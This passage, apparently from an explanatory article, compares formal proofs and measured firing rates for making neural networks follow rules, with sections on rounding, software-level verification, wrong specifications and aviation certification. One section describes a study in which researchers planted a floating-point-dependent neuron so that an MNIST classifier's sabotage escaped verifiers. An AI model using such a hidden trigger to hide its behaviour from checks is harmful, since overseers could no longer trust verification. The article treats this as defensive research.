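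A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest slope between any two of its points. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) likewise notes that if two training points of different classes are very close, a classifier that gets both right needs a large Lipschitz constant near them. If the slope were at most 1, the same change in the lead would require a distance of 1, the whole brightness range of a pixel.

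There are two ways to avoid such a steep slope. One is to leave a strip around the premise region where either label is acceptable. If the strip is 0.1 wide, a slope of 10 is enough. The other is to accept tiny leads near the edge. A lead that rises from −0.001 to +0.001 over one brightness step needs a slope of only 0.51, but then small errors in the arithmetic can change the label.

### Proofs and deployed arithmetic

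Most verifiers prove properties of a function on real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In 64-bit arithmetic, a computer working from left to right gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, but gets 1 for the reordered sum 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this effect to hide a network's behaviour from verifiers. They took an MNIST classifier and added a neuron that computes a sum of this kind. Depending on the sum's result, the classifier's labels either stay the same or nearly all become wrong. The result depends on the precision of the arithmetic in two of their five networks and on the order of addition in the other three.

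One of the precision-sensitive networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The accuracy of one order-sensitive network depended on how many images it processed at once. On a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, it was 0.11% for one image at a time and 98.11% for ten. On an ordinary processor with the Flux library, the two results were reversed.

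Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A verifier should have certified none of these images as robust if it was to be right about the network in every environment. All ten configurations met this standard on the easiest order-sensitive network, and four met it on the next. None met it on the hardest one or on the precision-sensitive network.

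The practical risk is smaller than these failures suggest. The precision trigger responded to a precision other than the verifier's, so verifying at the deployment precision might reveal it. The hardest order-sensitive network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments tested, although its weights allow it to. Szász and colleagues also built all five networks to deceive, so the results don't show how often rounding changes a label in a network built without that intent.

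If a verifier proves that the rule's label leads by at least m throughout the premise region, and rounding can change the lead by less than m, the rule also fires in the deployed network. For n additions or subtractions in any order, a standard estimate limits the rounding error to about n·u times the total size of the terms, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. If a neuron adds 784 terms of size 0.05, the limit is about 0.002. The limit is about 4 for the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which triggers the 32-bit version of the attack, so the estimate would flag the hidden neuron. But errors accumulate across layers, so the limit may become too loose to use in a deep network.

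### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can matter even for a single neuron. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

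They wrote 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program came with a property that they knew to be true or false, though in some cases they relied on an earlier verifier's answer. They gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 15 minutes per program. On average, a verifier gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest.

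CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, solved 162 problems with no wrong answers. On average, the verifiers solved 42% of the problems about single layers but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. They averaged 3% in the category with the most programs, which contains control networks from the neural-network verification competition. These tools are therefore far from able to verify an embedded rule in an image classifier.

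Manino and colleagues also rechecked known counterexamples on honest networks when they translated properties from the competition into C. For 206 of 208 false properties, at least one counterexample still worked in the C program. This suggests that rounding seldom changes the outcome in these small networks. This check doesn't show whether properties that verifiers had proved remain true in C, which matters more to someone relying on a proof.

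### When the written rule is wrong

A proof can also be correct for the deployed network and still guarantee the wrong behaviour, because the written premise may not match the property people care about. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this for local robustness with an MNIST classifier. For 87% of test images, the classifier is proven to give the original image's correct label to every image within an L∞ distance of 0.4.

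They then looked for changes within that distance that make people see a different digit. Their program searched for a similar training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the test image towards it. They also altered some images by hand. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by the program and 12% of those altered by hand. On many of these images, the proof guaranteed an answer that people considered wrong.

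A small change can alter the label people give an image, even though Yang and colleagues found that no two MNIST training images of different digits are closer than 0.737. Their theorem requires a separation of 2r, so it covers radii only up to about 0.37. Within that range, at a radius of 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues changed the human label in 21% of attempts with the program and 26% by hand. Few people write a digit halfway between a 3 and a 5, so the dataset gives little information about where one should become the other.

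A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect one is at least as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Their argument is that if every image of a digit were closer to other images of that digit than to any image of another digit, one could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

Planted triggers usually avoid this problem because the attacker intends exactly the pattern that the premise describes. An expert rule, however, may cover cases that the expert did not intend. For example, if a rule links a blood value above 7 to a disease, a healthy patient's result in different units could satisfy the premise, and a model guaranteed to follow the rule would misdiagnose that patient.

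Some premises have no agreed written form. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking. Automated systems routinely match new claims to claims people have already checked, but Kekatos and colleagues found no stated criterion for a correct match. Anyone who tests an edited fact under rewording has the same problem, because they must decide which prompts should elicit that fact.

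Sampling can measure this gap, but a proof can't, because it can only compare the model with the written rule. Tramèr and colleagues tested the intended property directly by comparing the model's answers with human judgements on altered images.

### The case for certainty

The best argument for certainty is that an attacker can search for a failing input and reuse it, however rare such inputs are. A proof over the whole premise region rules out failing inputs there, so nobody has to predict which inputs will occur. Unlike a measured firing rate, the proof also remains valid when the distribution of inputs changes.

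Small failure rates can also add up. If a task requires a rule to succeed 1,000 times, and each application fails independently with a probability of 0.1%, the task succeeds only 37% of the time. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, so a rule that applies a million times a year could still fail 300 times a year. This may be acceptable for a rule that sorts letters, but not for one that prevents serious injuries.

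Nor does certainty have to be expensive. Where a wrapper can enforce the rule, accepting 99% would leave an avoidable risk.

### The case for a stated probability

The strongest argument for accepting a probability instead of a proof is that many useful rules, such as those about the meaning of a prompt, don't have a premise that a program can test. For these rules, insisting on proof means either measuring nothing or proving something narrower. Proofs over wide premise regions also work only for small networks or simple premises, while a tester can estimate a firing rate for a model of any size.

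Failures elsewhere in the system may also limit the value of certainty. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 10,000 uses, and the network breaks the rule once in a million. Guaranteeing that the network never breaks it would remove only about 1% of the failures. The money might be better spent on improving the sensor or checking whether the rule is right.

This last argument does not hold if an attacker can choose inputs that make the network fail but cannot control the sensor. The argument about wrong specifications also applies to firing rates, because measuring them requires a definition of success, which can be wrong. Human judgement can correct this, but the effort it takes limits the number of samples.

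### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation regulators have to decide what evidence is enough to approve software that can cause deaths. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) compares the approaches of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). EASA asks developers to show "at an adequate level of confidence" that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and to provide measurable bounds on how well a model generalises. Both requirements are closer to a stated probability than to a proof for every input.

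Regulators compensate for the remaining uncertainty by limiting where networks may be used. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first exclude machine learning from items in the two most critical assurance levels. The FAA's early test case was a small network with a low criticality level that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, who makes the decision. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying its proposed framework adjusts requirements to a system's authority and effect on safety.

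Bezzecchi and colleagues also explain why 100% test coverage can be nearly meaningless for a neural network. In conventional software, coverage is the share of the code that the tests have run. But every input runs through all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

The guidance requires developers to document any conversion of the trained model for deployment and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. If they change the hardware or software that runs the model, they must work out which parts of the evidence still apply. These requirements address the weakness that Szász and colleagues exploited, though documentation alone wouldn't reveal a deliberately hidden trigger.

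The standards are unfinished. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ED-324, a process standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use AI, as still under development. EASA is exploring formal methods as one way to meet its requirements, but Bezzecchi and colleagues don't describe a general duty to prove behaviour on every input.

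### Choosing a standard

The choice depends mainly on whether a program can test the premise, and on what happens if the rule fails.

| Situation | Suitable standard |
|---|---|
| A program can test the premise, and the rule prescribes one answer | Certain firing, enforced by a wrapper |
| The premise is a set of ranges, and several outputs are allowed | A constraint layer or a proof for the whole region, with a margin for rounding |
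| The premise concerns meaning, nobody is choosing inputs to cause failures, and failures do limited harm | A stated firing rate, with the input distribution and marking method |
| The premise concerns meaning, and an attacker or severe harm is likely | No firing rate is enough by itself; limit what the model's answer can cause |

In the last case, a separate mechanism can prevent the harm when the rule fails. For example, a program can require a person's approval before making a payment, whatever the model recommends. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examines a related approach, run-time assurance, in its study of risk reduction in aviation.

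A proof for part of the input space can also support such a mechanism. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, suggest using verified regions as guards while a network is running. If an input lies in a region where a verifier has proved the required behaviour, the system uses the network's answer. Otherwise, it can switch to a simpler controller or ask a person. This gives certainty where a proof exists, but the system will seldom use the network if most real inputs lie outside the verified regions.

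Requiring a perfect score on converted inputs makes sense mainly when there is another reason to expect one. In a tree ensemble with inserted nodes, the path check already guarantees firing, so a single failed test reveals a programming error. In a network without a proof, a failure is still worth investigating. But rejecting the network for one failure in 10,000 makes sense only if the application can't tolerate that failure, and in that case passing all 10,000 tests wouldn't have been enough to accept the network either.
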